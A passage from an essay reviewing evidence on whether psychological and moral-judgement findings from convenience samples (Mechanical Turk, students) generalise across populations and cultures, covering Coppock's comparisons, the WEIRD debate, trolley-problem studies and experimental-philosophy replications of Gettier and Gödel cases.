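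Sampling error lowers such correlations, so the true correlation is probably higher than 0.85. For three of the studies, Coppock also recruited a new national sample in 2015. The effects found on Mechanical Turk correlated at 0.90 with those in the original national samples and at 0.96 with those in the new one, while the original and new national effects correlated at 0.85. The Mechanical Turk workers therefore matched the original results about as well as a second national sample did, although this comparison covers only ten effects.

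Krupnikov and Levine (2014), in *Cross-Sample Comparisons and External Validity*, got a less encouraging result. They ran four experiments in parallel on students, Mechanical Turk workers and a national sample from the polling firm YouGov, which matches volunteers to the population instead of drawing people at random. They expected the effects to differ between subgroups. They concluded that the students and the national sample behaved as theory predicted once they accounted for the relevant moderators, but the crowdworkers did not. Coppock later calculated from their data that the Mechanical Turk and YouGov effects correlated at only 0.41.

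While reanalysing the data, Coppock found an error in the program that Krupnikov and Levine had used to compare the samples. Their correction gives new results for all 27 comparisons. The number of significant differences at the 5% level falls from 14 to 5, and the number between YouGov and Mechanical Turk falls from six of nine to one. Among political independents who read a news article, for example, the estimated effect was 0.73 on Mechanical Turk and −0.27 in the national sample. The original article reported this gap as highly significant, but its corrected p-value is 0.15.

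The corrected results do not show that the samples agree. Estimates of 0.73 and −0.27 would be a serious disagreement if both were accurate, but the experiments were too small to establish whether they are. Some of the shortfall from 0.85 to 0.41 could therefore be noise. The clearest difference remaining after the correction is in the first experiment, where the effect was 0.66 among students, 0.20 on Mechanical Turk and 0.22 in the national sample. The student data alone would have given the right direction but an effect three times the national one.

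### Twenty-seven pairs, subgroup by subgroup

Average effects in convenience and national samples might agree because the effects are nearly the same for everyone, or because the differences between people happen to be unrelated to who joins Mechanical Turk. If the effects are nearly the same for everyone, almost any sample will do for the next experiment. Otherwise, a Mechanical Turk sample will do only if the differences are again unrelated to who joins.

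Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix reanalysed 27 of the study pairs from the two earlier projects to try to tell these explanations apart (*Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, 2018). They divided respondents into 16 overlapping subgroups by age, education, gender, race, party and ideology, and estimated each experiment's effect within each subgroup in both samples. Some studies lacked data on some traits, which left 393 comparisons.

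The two samples gave significantly different effects in 59 of the 393 comparisons, or 15%. If every true effect had been identical in the two samples, chance would have produced about 20 such differences, so some of them are probably real, even allowing for the overlap between subgroups. The effects differed more in size than in direction, and the two samples never gave significant effects with opposite signs.

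Coppock and colleagues prefer to judge agreement by the slope of a line that predicts the national effect from the Mechanical Turk effect, after correcting for sampling error. A slope of 1 means the two effects are equal in size, whereas a correlation would be perfect even if every effect were twice as large in one sample. The slopes for the 16 subgroups ranged from 0.71 to 1.01, and 15 were below 1, which suggests that effects were somewhat larger on Mechanical Turk. But the confidence intervals were wide, and only the one for conservatives (0.52 to 0.99) excluded 1.

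To separate the two explanations, Coppock and colleagues compared subgroups within each experiment. If a text really persuades older people more than younger people, the older subgroup should show the larger effect in both samples. But the subgroups with larger effects in the national version did not reliably show larger effects on Mechanical Turk, and in most experiments all the subgroup effects were close to the overall average. A formal test found that the pattern of subgroup effects differed between the two samples in only two of the 27 pairs. Coppock and colleagues conclude that the averages agree mainly because effects in experiments of this kind are nearly uniform.

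The data fit this explanation, but they would also fit moderate differences hidden by noise, and the subgroups were smaller than the article implies. The article reports 101,745 survey responses, but the analyses use 69,599 observations. The 2026 *Errata on Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* explain that the larger figure includes everyone in the survey waves that carried the experiments, and counts a wave once for each experiment it carried. The estimates are unchanged. For one experiment, the article lists 1,206 people in the national sample, but the analysis used 396, of whom 35% were aged 18 to 39. If those roughly 139 people were split evenly between the two versions, the effect among them has a margin of error of about 0.33 standard deviations, which is larger than a typical effect in these studies.

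Coppock's earlier article tests whether effects differ between people without dividing them into subgroups. If a text moves every reader by the same amount, their answers should have the same distribution as the control group's, only shifted. He found significant departures from this pattern in 1 of 40 comparisons in the original studies and 8 of 40 on Mechanical Turk, where the samples were generally larger. In his simulation, an experiment with 500 people per version has about an 80% chance of detecting individual effects that vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. Effects would vary that much if a text moved half its readers by 0.4 and the rest not at all, for an average effect of 0.2. Very large differences between people are therefore unlikely in most of these experiments, but the tests could easily have missed differences half as large as the average effect.

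Coppock and colleagues concede that larger samples would reveal differences, but argue that differences can't be large if they take such large samples to find. This is a fair reply if the question is whether an argument persuades Americans at all. It is weaker if the question is how large the effect is in one group, since a text that moves one group by 0.1 and another by 0.3 is three times as effective in the second.

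The agreement between the averages is in one respect better evidence than the subgroup analysis. Crowdworkers may differ from other Americans in unrecorded ways, such as their patience with long texts or practice at answering surveys. If those traits had strongly changed the effects, the averages would have differed too.

All the participants were United States residents answering online, and most of the experiments tried to change an attitude with a message or a choice of words. Some touched on moral questions, such as the death penalty and the harsh interrogation of terrorist suspects, but they did not sample moral dilemmas systematically. Many had passed peer review before anyone collected data, and Coppock warns that they may be of unusually high quality. Both samples also responded in the same survey setting, so they can agree on an effect that would be smaller outside it. Druckman and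 Kam describe experiments by Arceneaux and Johnson in which the effects of political messages fell sharply once participants could choose whether to receive them. Using a national sample would not have corrected the overestimate if participants still had to read the message.

### Why agreement on effects leaves levels open

Coppock computed each effect by subtracting the control group's average answer from the treated group's average answer in the same sample, so any general difference in opinion between the samples cancelled out. The correlation of 0.85 therefore does not measure how many people hold an opinion.

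Mechanical Turk workers held more liberal views than the national samples, but the effects among them still matched the national ones. A lecturer may therefore reasonably expect that a change to a story that softens her students' verdicts on a character will also soften those of other adults in her country, if the story resembles the texts in these experiments. The experiments give her no reason to think that the share of her students who condemn the character is close to the national share. Basil (2024), in *Student Samples in Research*, similarly considers student samples useful where a clear theory gives grounds to expect the same mechanism in everyone, but likely to mislead in studies that set out to describe the population.

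### Variation from site to site

If samples mattered a great deal, an experiment repeated in many places should work in some and fail in others. Klein and colleagues (2018) looked for this variation in *Many Labs 2*, which repeated the experiments behind 28 published psychological findings. They collected 125 samples with 15,305 participants in 36 countries and territories, and ran each experiment on about half of the samples. One of the findings concerned moral judgements about a runaway trolley, where one person's death would save several others.

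Fifteen of the 28 findings held up, meaning that all the samples together showed a significant effect in the original direction. Eleven of the effects varied between samples by more than chance would explain, and these were mostly effects that were large overall. Only one effect that was close to zero overall varied this way. Findings that failed had generally failed everywhere, so the choice of participants could not easily explain the failures. Klein and colleagues concluded that the size of an effect depended more on the effect being studied than on the sample or setting.

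This supports the claim that many effects are fairly uniform and extends it beyond the United States. But most of the 125 samples were themselves convenience samples, largely students and people recruited online, so the results could be very similar across sites and still not hold for people with little schooling.

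## Comparisons of moral and social judgement across societies

A claim about all human groups covers foragers, herders and subsistence farmers as well as students and internet users, but only a few projects have given all of these groups the same tasks.

### The argument that WEIRD participants are outliers

*The Weirdest People in the World* (2009) is the preprint of the review that gave WEIRD participants their name. In it, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan argue that researchers can safely generalise from a narrow sample to the species if there is good evidence that people vary little in the trait concerned, or if the sample lies near the middle of the human range, so that conclusions from it will not be far wrong for most people. They argue that researchers usually assume the first condition without checking it, and that WEIRD participants often do not meet the second. The abstract of the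 published version, *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), describes these participants as "frequent outliers".

The review makes four successively narrower comparisons. It compares people in industrialised societies with people in small-scale ones, then Westerners with people in other industrialised societies, then Americans with other Westerners, and finally American students or graduates with other Americans. Henrich and colleagues call this arrangement a rhetorical device and do not rank societies on a single scale. They also take no position on whether culture, environment or genes produce the differences.

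The first case is a visual judgement, the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines of equal length have fins at their ends, and the line whose fins point outwards looks longer. In the 1960s Segall and colleagues tested people in 16 societies, 14 of them small-scale, and measured how much longer the shorter-looking line had to be for a person to judge the two equal. American undergraduates needed it to be about a fifth longer, the largest figure of any group. The illusion was undetectable among San foragers of the Kalahari and in one other population. Segall and colleagues suggested that people acquire the illusion by growing up among the straight edges and square corners of carpentered buildings. A second illusion, based on perspective drawing, varied little between the societies they studied.

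The second case concerns fairness. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of real money with an anonymous partner, and neither gets anything if the partner refuses. If both players cared only about money, the partner would accept any positive offer, so the proposer would offer the minimum. Participants in industrialised countries, mostly students, typically offer 40% to 50%, and their partners often refuse offers below about 30%. Nowak, Page and Sigmund took such figures to describe humans in general and built an evolutionary model to explain them. The model matched the students' behaviour only when players could learn how their partners had acted before, and Nowak and colleagues concluded that humans had evolved a sense of fairness suited to a world where people have reputations.

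Two later projects ran the game with people drawn at random from 23 small-scale societies. In societies where people deal with each other only face to face, proposers made low offers and partners did not refuse them, much as the original model, which left out reputation, had predicted. Among the 15 societies in the second project, non-student American adults made the second-highest average offers, after the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. In the *dictator game*, where the partner cannot refuse, the Americans gave the most, nearly twice as much as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia.

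Henrich and colleagues measure a society's willingness to punish by the offer that would earn a proposer the most money, given how often people there refuse each amount. If partners accept a tenth of the pot four times in ten but always accept half, offering a tenth earns the proposer 36% of the pot on average and offering half earns 50%. This income-maximising offer was equally high among Americans and the Sursurunga, and five times as high as in 70% of the other societies. Average offers rose with a society's involvement in markets and its participation in a world religion. Henrich and colleagues point out that a theorist with only Tsimane data would never have added reputation to the model.

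Offers in these games measure levels of behaviour, but the review also describes an experimental effect that did not generalise across societies. Fehr and Gächter had found that students in Zurich contributed more to a common fund once they could pay to punish free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran comparable experiments with undergraduates in a range of industrialised countries. In about half of their samples, many participants also paid to punish people who had contributed more than the punisher, which eliminated the gain in cooperation. All the participants were students, so the choice of students over other adults cannot explain the difference.

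These exceptions are strong evidence against particular universality claims, such as that everyone sees the Müller-Lyer illusion. The claim that WEIRD people are *frequent* outliers is harder to assess, because the review does not estimate a rate. Henrich and colleagues had to use whatever comparisons existed, and few of those included small-scale societies. Researchers may also be more inclined to test people in such societies when they expect a different result there. The review also lists similarities, including the recognition of basic facial expressions and the rough estimation of quantities. Nobody has tested a random sample of psychological findings around the world, so a lecturer can't use the review to estimate how likely her students are to be outliers in how they judge broken promises.

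### Objections to the WEIRD label

The journal printed 28 commentaries with the article. Neuroanthropology's *We agree it’s WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?*, an anthropologist's review of the exchange, is enthusiastic about the main argument but finds the comparison of Americans with other Westerners among its thinnest parts. In one commentary, Paul Rozin wrote that nobody had documented this variation so thoroughly before. Others, including Richard Shweder, and Nicolas Baumard with Dan Sperber, were less optimistic than Henrich and colleagues about the remedy. Recruiting more varied participants may not correct the questions and methods if these are themselves products of one culture.

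The reviewer objects that the label is too coarse. Its five words name traits that Westerners like to mention when they describe themselves, and none of these traits necessarily causes a given difference between societies. A Brazilian visitor to an American campus was struck instead by how alike the students were in dress and manner. Differences in how adults talk to infants might explain some results better than wealth or democracy does, and a poor family may raise its children much as its richer neighbours do. The contrast between "Western" and "small-scale" also leaves out the city dwellers of Asia, Africa and Latin America, who may be the largest group.

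Henrich and colleagues partly anticipate this objection in a footnote, where they suggest placing societies in a space of many dimensions instead of dividing them into two groups. Neuroanthropology presents this as the more useful idea. Henrich and colleagues' own data support it, since the society closest to the Americans in willingness to punish was a small-scale one in Papua New Guinea. Someone planning a replication who suspects that courts and written contracts shape reactions to broken promises would therefore learn little by adding a non-Western country where both are common.

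### Intentions and excuses in ten societies

Most Western adults judge a deliberate harm more harshly than an accidental one, and many psychologists have taken this to be universal. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones, Los Angeles and the rural community of Storozhnitsa. Each of the 322 participants heard four short stories in which someone hit another person, poisoned a village well, took another's bag or broke a food taboo. In one story the act was deliberate and in another it was accidental. The other two did not mention intention but gave the person a motive for or against the act. Participants then rated how bad the act was, whether it deserved punishment and what others would think of the person.

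Across all ten societies, intent or motive multiplied the odds of a judgement one step harsher on a five-point scale by five, which would raise a 50% chance to 83%. The factor was about 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and 1.5 for the food taboo. The effect was largest in the two Western societies. It was not statistically significant overall among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa, where local norms discourage speculation about other people's reasons.

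A second set of stories all described one man striking another, with different excuses. Virtually every society treated self-defence and the need to get past someone to put out a fire as strong excuses. No society judged the attacker less harshly for sincerely believing that hitting weak people was good for them. Insanity and honest mistakes excused a great deal in Los Angeles but nothing on Yasawa. Barrett and colleagues conclude that reasons for action play some part in moral judgement in every society they studied, but reject the stronger claim that reasons play much the same part everywhere.

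The samples were small for claims about any one society. Across the ten societies, 322 people each judged four stories, which gives an average of about 16 answers per society for each combination of wrong and level of intent. The pooled results are firmer. In Barrett and colleagues' statistical model, the average effect of intent is 1.62 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.51 between societies. If effects follow a bell curve across societies, as such models assume, intent multiplies the odds of a harsher judgement by between about 2 and 14 in 95% of societies. The direction of the effect would then be close to universal but its size would vary widely, though ten societies give only a rough estimate of that variation.

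Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, have since proposed that every society considers intentions in some contexts and ignores them in others. They argue against a popular reading of these results, that some cultures pay less attention to other people's minds. They cite a survey of ethnographic records by Curtin and colleagues, who found rules of liability that disregard intention in 16 of the 38 societies with usable information. Those rules typically concern homicide and often serve to compensate the victim's family. In Madagascar, people expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. But Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, show that the same communities understand the role of intention when they reason about other wrongs. Someone who kills a neighbour's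 chicken by accident owes an apology and a replacement, while someone who does it deliberately faces the village assembly.

Barrett and Saxe also draw on the 2016 model, but this part of their case is weaker. They note that the interaction between society and story accounted for about twice as much variation as the interaction between society and intent. But the larger term measures how severely each society judges each kind of wrong, whatever the intent. The effect of intent itself varied about equally between societies (variance 0.26), between stories (0.25) and, in a further model, between particular combinations of the two (0.23). On these figures, societies do differ in the general weight they give to intent, by about as much as that weight differs between kinds of wrong. The excuses that every society accepted are better evidence for Barrett and Saxe's claim that none of these societies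 ignores reasons altogether.

All of this assumes that people in the ten societies were answering the same questions. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a post on the website Cognition and Culture, Dan Sperber questioned whether notions such as "bad person", "on purpose" and "punish" are similar enough across cultures for anyone to compare the ratings as numbers. The Yasawans had given almost the same mild rating to every wrong in the first set of stories, and Sperber thought they might have decided that the proper response was to point to the middle of the scale. The theft in the story also took place among strangers, whereas nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else, and villagers there consider stealing from a tourist resort more acceptable than stealing from a neighbour.

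Barrett replied in the comments that differences of interpretation might explain some, much or all of the variation. He wrote that his team had chosen to gather comparable answers from many places, even though this meant understanding each place less deeply. Another commentator, Thom Scott-Phillips, asked how the article could then claim that moral judgements vary, when the data directly show only variation in answers.

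The second set of stories is evidence against Sperber's suggestion about the scale. Yasawans judged a blow struck in self-defence more leniently than an unprovoked one, so their answers did vary with the story. His point about strangers is harder to dismiss. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn a wrong less if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it. The same story about strangers in a market may therefore be understood as a story about near neighbours in one society and about remote outsiders in another.

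### Trolley cases in dozens of countries

Researchers have posed trolley problems in more countries than any other family of moral questions. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man into its path. In Loop, the bystander diverts the trolley to a track that curves back towards the five, where one person's body stops it. The death is a side effect in Switch but a means of rescue in Loop and Footbridge, and only Footbridge requires physical force against the victim.

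The largest collection of such answers comes from the Moral Machine, a widely shared website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Awad and colleagues reported on millions of these choices in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). The site also had a section with the three classic trolley cases. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed the responses of 70,000 people who had answered all three. Of the roughly 20,000 who also filled in an optional survey, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college.

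As with the *Literary Digest* poll, more replies would not have corrected for who chose to reply. Comparisons between countries can also show a false difference if the site attracts a different mix of visitors in each. If 60% of young graduates and 40% of everyone else in two countries would accept some sacrifice, and young graduates make up a tenth of each population, the true level is 42% in both. If young graduates are 80% of the site's visitors in the first country and 40% in the second, the site will record 56% and 48%. With a million visitors from each, the margin of error on this difference is under 0.2 points, so an analyst would find overwhelming evidence of a cultural difference between two identical countries. No number of visitors could settle the claim about how a car ought to behave.

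The ordering of the three cases is much better supported than the levels of acceptance, because each visitor answered all three. On average across countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and all 42 countries showed the same order. Awad and colleagues note that in Many Labs 2, which covered 19 countries for these cases, two countries showed a non-significant preference for Loop over Switch. Those two had a median of only 39 people per case. If the true shares are 81% and 72% and different people answer each case, samples of that size will reverse the order by chance about one time in six.

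The 42 countries were those where at least 200 visitors finished all three cases, not a random sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, finding the same order in all 42 would still allow for it to fail in up to 7% of countries. No African country reached the threshold, and neither did any mainly Arabic-speaking country, although the site was available in Arabic.

The three scenarios ranked in the same order everywhere. The difference between Switch and Loop converged towards a single small value in the countries with the most visitors, so most of its apparent variation was probably noise. The difference between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large and varied more among countries with many visitors, which suggests that countries really differ in how people react to pushing someone.

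Willingness to accept the sacrifice varied widely. Americans were much more willing than people in China or Japan, but Awad and colleagues warn against treating this difference as the gap between West and East. The United States was among the most accepting Western countries, while China and Japan were among the least accepting in Asia, so studies that compared only these countries probably exaggerated the gap. Results from smaller studies also conflict. Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016), in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, questioned 659 people online and found that Russians and Westerners alike judged harm worse if it came from an action, served as a means or involved physical contact, but that the Russians were less willing than the Westerners to accept the sacrifice. Ahlenius and Tännsjö, who used random samples of 1,000 people, did not find this gap between Russians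 and Americans, though the Chinese in their survey were less accepting than either.

Awad and colleagues suggest that the variation in levels is due to *relational mobility*, the ease with which people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. People who endorse sacrifice tend to seem less trustworthy, and a bad reputation does more harm where it is hard to find new friends. In the 23 countries with a measure of relational mobility, it correlated at between 0.56 and 0.67 with acceptance of the sacrifice, and the association remained after controlling for individualism, national income and religiosity. The association came mostly from the Asian countries, and the reported figures imply that there were only six of these. Visitors to the site may also be less typical of the population in some of these countries than in others. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance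 of sacrifice among horticulturalists in Nicaragua. If relationships in such close-knit communities are hard to replace, as seems likely, the explanation would have predicted low acceptance.

*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated American experiments by Greene and colleagues in 45 countries. Participants rated a sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable) in a trolley story and in another about a speedboat. Before exclusions, the first experiment had 7,744 participants and the second had 19,340. Physical force against the victim made the sacrifice less acceptable in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries.

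The second experiment also tested whether force matters more when the death is a means than when it is a side effect. The Western group showed this pattern. In the Eastern and Southern groups, the result depended on which participants the researchers excluded, so whether the pattern is universal remains an open question. Bago and colleagues found no strong association between a country's individualism and its people's judgements of the dilemmas.

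### Comparable people and comparable answers

Many studies that span dozens of countries recruit at universities because their collaborators work there. *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization*, for example, uses moral judgements from 6,665 people, with an average age of 21.6, at 41 universities in 35 countries. Using students everywhere makes countries easier to compare only if students differ from their compatriots in the same way in each country, and Hanel and Vione found that on several attitudes they do not. If students are 10 points more permissive than the public in one country and 10 points less permissive in another, two countries with identical publics will appear to be 20 points apart. Student samples can also hide differences between countries, since people who have spent years in similar schools may resemble one another more than their grandparents would.

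Translation adds a separate difficulty. For the trolley cases, Awad and colleagues used *back-translation*, in which one translator translates the text and another translates it back, so that the researchers can compare the result with the original. This catches wrong words, but it does not show whether readers treat a trolley case as an odd puzzle or as a story about real workmen, or whether they consider it polite to give a stranger an extreme answer.

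People's habits in using a rating scale affect average ratings and the differences between ratings in different ways. If people in one country rate everything a point lower than others would on Bago and colleagues' nine-point scale, every average falls by a point, but the difference between the ratings for flipping a switch and pushing a man does not change. If people instead avoid the ends of the scale and fit all their answers between 3 and 7, they use half the range, so a gap of 2 points shrinks to 1, although the order of the two cases stays the same. A smaller gap in one country may therefore mean that people there care less about the push, or only that they avoid extreme numbers.

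## Philosophical thought experiments put to students and the public

A philosopher who writes that "we" would not call something knowledge has usually asked only colleagues. Around 2000, a few philosophers began putting standard thought experiments to students and reported that the answers depended on cultural background. Two of these reports became famous. Later studies did not find the difference described in the first, but they mostly confirmed the one in the second. Philosophers still dispute whether this second difference reflects different views about names or only different readings of the question.

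### True beliefs that are right by luck

A *Gettier case* is one in which a well-founded belief is true only by luck, as when a woman reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Edmund Gettier published cases of this kind in 1963. Most philosophers judge that people in them lack knowledge, which is largely why few still hold that knowledge is simply justified true belief.

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, tested whether students share this judgement. They drew on the psychologist Richard Nisbett's idea that East Asians tend to classify things by resemblance, while Westerners pay more attention to causes. A Gettier case closely resembles an ordinary case of knowledge, but there is a problem with how the person came to hold the belief. If so, East Asians should be more likely than Westerners to say that the person knows.

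In the story the students read, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks that she drives an American car. He doesn't know that the Buick has been stolen and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it. Of the 66 Western students, 49 (74%) chose "only believes", the usual answer among philosophers, compared with 10 of the 23 East Asian students (43%) and 9 of the 23 students whose families came from the Indian subcontinent (39%).

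All the participants in this experiment by Weinberg and colleagues were undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey, most of them in introductory classes and large lectures. The researchers nonetheless remarked that, if the results were robust, what counts as knowledge on the Ganges does not count as knowledge on the Mississippi. They had at first set aside the answers from the South Asian group, for which they had no prediction, and analysed them only after the East Asian result came in.

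The majority among the East Asian students was also very small, and would have reversed if two of the 13 who said that Bob knows had answered differently. Even if the 23 students had been a random sample, the margin of error on their 43% would have been about 20 points. The gap between East Asian and Western students was nevertheless statistically significant (p = 0.006).

A second set of stories shows how heavily Weinberg and colleagues relied on small groups. In the first version, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he always estimates the temperature correctly, though he is unaware of this. Of 189 Western students, 32% said that he knows the temperature, compared with 12% of 25 East Asian students. In another version, scientists sent by the elders of the community do the rewiring, and 35% of 217 Western students and 25% of 20 East Asian students said that he knows. Weinberg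 and colleagues reported that the difference had disappeared, as they had predicted, because East Asians give more weight to the community. However, the gap had shrunk only from 20 points to 10, and the margin of error on that change is about 25 points. In a third version, where everyone on an island acquires the same ability, the Western group had ten people.

Weinberg and colleagues also approached adults near shops in New Brunswick, New Jersey, and gave them gift certificates for taking part. In one story, a man correctly identifies a zebra at the zoo but could not have told it from a cleverly disguised mule. Eight of the 24 people who had never been to college said he knew it was a zebra, compared with four of the 34 who had. The researchers called all their findings preliminary and said they aimed to shift the burden of argument onto philosophers who relied on their own intuitions.

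### Three attempts to find the difference again

Three later studies repeated the Buick experiment, and none found the ethnic difference. In *On Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2015), Hamid Seyedsayamdost collected four sets of data, two online and two in person, and found no significant ethnic or socioeconomic differences. Nagel, San Juan and Mar reported another replication in *Lay Denial of Knowledge for Justified True Beliefs* (2013), as did Kim and Yuan in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition* (2015). The table gives the share of each group who denied that Bob knows.

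| Study | Students | Western or white | East Asian | South Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weinberg and colleagues | Rutgers | 74% of 66 | 43% of 23 | 39% of 23 |
| Nagel and colleagues | Canadian undergraduates | 68% of 63 | 71% of 21 | 57% of 42 |
| Kim and Yuan | Yale | 86% of 58 | 85% of 82 | not reported |

Kim and Yuan ran the most direct test. They used the original wording and answer options, surveyed students in person in the same part of the United States, and recruited more than three times as many East Asians as the first study. They found a gap of under one point, with a margin of error of about 12, so a gap of 31 points like the one at Rutgers is very unlikely in the population they sampled. The two groups were also almost equally confident in denying that Bob knows.

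The Canadian evidence is less direct. The Buick story came last, after 16 others, and the East Asian group was as small as in the original study, too small to settle the matter on its own. The 11-point gap for South Asians has a margin of error of about 19 points, so a gap as large as the original 35 points is unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. Nagel and colleagues found no significant difference across all six ethnic groups, although the smaller groups varied widely.

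Nagel and colleagues also asked the question in two steps. Students first said whether Bob knows. Those who said yes then chose between saying that he knows and saying that he feels as if he knows but actually doesn't. Of the 177 students in the analysis, 62% first said yes, but after the second question 59% counted as denying knowledge. The second question could only add denials, since students who had already said no didn't get it. This doesn't undermine the comparison between ethnic groups, because the questions were the same for every group. The claim that most people deny knowledge in this case is weaker, because it holds only if one counts the answers after the second step.

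The wording of the answer options also calls for caution. Nagel and colleagues cite an experiment by Cullen in which people denied knowledge more often when choosing between "really knows" and "only believes" than when choosing between "knows" and "does not know".

The East Asian participants at Yale and in the Canadian sample were all studying at Western universities. Nagel and colleagues warned that some of their participants probably came from families that had been in Canada for two or three generations, and might therefore answer like the majority. Kim and Yuan partly addressed this by comparing East Asian students who had grown up speaking English with those who had not, and found that 87% and 84%, respectively, denied knowledge. They also pointed out that the same worry applies to the students at Rutgers. If those students were too assimilated to represent East Asia, their answers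 could not have shown a cultural difference.

### Gettier cases outside North America

Stephen Stich, one of the three philosophers behind the 2001 experiment, later worked with Edouard Machery and several colleagues to test Gettier cases on people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States for *Gettier Across Cultures* (2017). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants in all four countries tended to say that the person in the case lacked knowledge, and Machery and his co-authors suggested that people everywhere might share a core of ideas about knowledge. The study is much better evidence about India and Japan than any survey in New Jersey, but it covers only four countries, all with large publishing and university systems, and leaves out most of the world's societies.

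Turri and colleagues (2015) presented people with a Gettier case, in which someone's true belief concerned a genuine object that might easily have been a counterfeit. They found no evidence that people were less willing to attribute knowledge in this case than in a matching ordinary one. *Registered Replication Report* describes a repetition of the experiment by many laboratories, with two added stories and 4,724 participants in 19 regions. Each participant judged both ordinary and Gettier cases. People were 1.86 times as likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary cases. The effect was smallest for the original story, where it was about the size that Turri and colleagues had observed.

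So luck does make people less willing to attribute knowledge, at least on average across these regions and stories. But this ratio alone does not show whether most people deny knowledge in a Gettier case. If 93% attribute knowledge in the ordinary case and 50% in the Gettier case, the ratio is 1.86, and it is about the same if the shares are 60% and 32%. A claim about what "we" would call knowledge needs the shares themselves. The variation between stories is another reason for caution, because according to the report it suggests that judgements may also depend on details unrelated to knowledge, such as what the person in the story is like.

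People may also use the word "know" more loosely than philosophers do. A study summarised on The Experimental Philosophy Blog varied how strongly someone believed a claim, how good their reasons were and whether the claim was true. More than half of the participants attributed knowledge of false claims when the belief was strong. Only about a quarter attributed knowledge when the belief was true and well supported but weak. Weinberg and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty and included a story about a man who has a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads and happens to be right. Almost nobody in any group said that he knew, so their participants did not treat every strong hunch as knowledge. They might still have treated a firm and reasonable conviction, such as Bob's, as knowledge in this looser sense.

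### Gödel and Schmidt

The second famous case concerns names. According to *descriptivism*, a name refers to whoever best fits the description that speakers associate with it. If all you have heard about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, then by "Gödel" you mean whoever proved it. According to the *causal-historical* theory, a name refers to the person who was originally given it, and each later speaker learns the name from an earlier one. Once the name has been given, the description speakers associate with it doesn't affect whom it refers to and may be entirely false.

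The philosopher Saul Kripke used an invented story to decide between them. Suppose that a man called Schmidt actually proved the theorem, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. On the descriptivist theory, people whose only belief about Gödel is that he proved the theorem have been talking about Schmidt all along. Kripke thought this was plainly wrong, because they are talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him. According to *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (Machery, Mallon and colleagues, 2004), almost all philosophers agree with Kripke, including most of his opponents.

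Machery and colleagues gave the Gödel story and three others to students in classrooms at Rutgers and the University of Hong Kong. After exclusions, 31 Western students from Rutgers and 41 Chinese students from Hong Kong remained. All of them read the stories in English, the language of instruction at the Hong Kong university. In the Gödel story, they had to say whether John, who has learned only that Gödel proved the theorem, is talking about the person who really proved it or the person who took the credit when he uses the name "Gödel". A matching story was about a Chinese astronomer believed to have determined the times of the solstices.

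Each student got one point for each answer that agreed with Kripke. The average was 1.13 out of 2 in New Jersey and 0.63 in Hong Kong, so students gave Kripke's answer 57% and 32% of the time. Machery and colleagues had predicted this direction from the same ideas about resemblance and causation behind the Buick experiment. A pilot study with 19 Western students in Charleston and 32 students in Hong Kong had found a similar difference. The main study shows that the two student groups probably differed, but it gives only a rough idea of how much, since the 25-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points.

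Students also disagreed within each classroom. Machery and colleagues thought the same person might side with Kripke on one occasion and not on another, but the spread of the scores suggests more consistency than this. If students' answers to the two stories had been unrelated, the standard deviation would have been about 0.70 in New Jersey and 0.66 in Hong Kong. It was 0.88 and 0.84, so students who agreed with Kripke about one story tended to agree with him about the other, at least within a single session.

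The other two stories, modelled on Kripke's example of the biblical Jonah, showed no difference between New Jersey and Hong Kong. In one, German schoolchildren learn that a merciless warrior called Attila founded Germany. Centuries of retelling have turned a gentle Polish nobleman called Raditra into this figure, and no true detail remains. Descriptivism implies that the children are not talking about any real person, while Kripke's view implies that they are talking about Raditra. The average scores were 1.23 in New Jersey and 1.32 in Hong Kong. Machery and colleagues suggested that the stories might have been too long to follow, or that people in both places might dislike interpreting a speaker as talking about nobody. Either could be true, but their general prediction about names held for only one of the two kinds of story.

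Unlike the Buick result, the Gödel result has mostly been confirmed. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, Knobe argues that demographic differences in intuitions are rare, but he accepts this one as real. He cites two later confirmations and a contrary result from a replication project led by Florian Cova. There is still little evidence on the Jonah stories. Noah van Dongen, Matteo Colombo, Felipe Romero and Jan Sprenger meta-analysed surveys about the reference of names in 2021. One of the four wrote in a comment under Leiter Reports' *Do philosophical intuitions vary across demographic groups?* that they had not analysed the Jonah stories separately because too few people had judged them.

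### What the students took the question to mean

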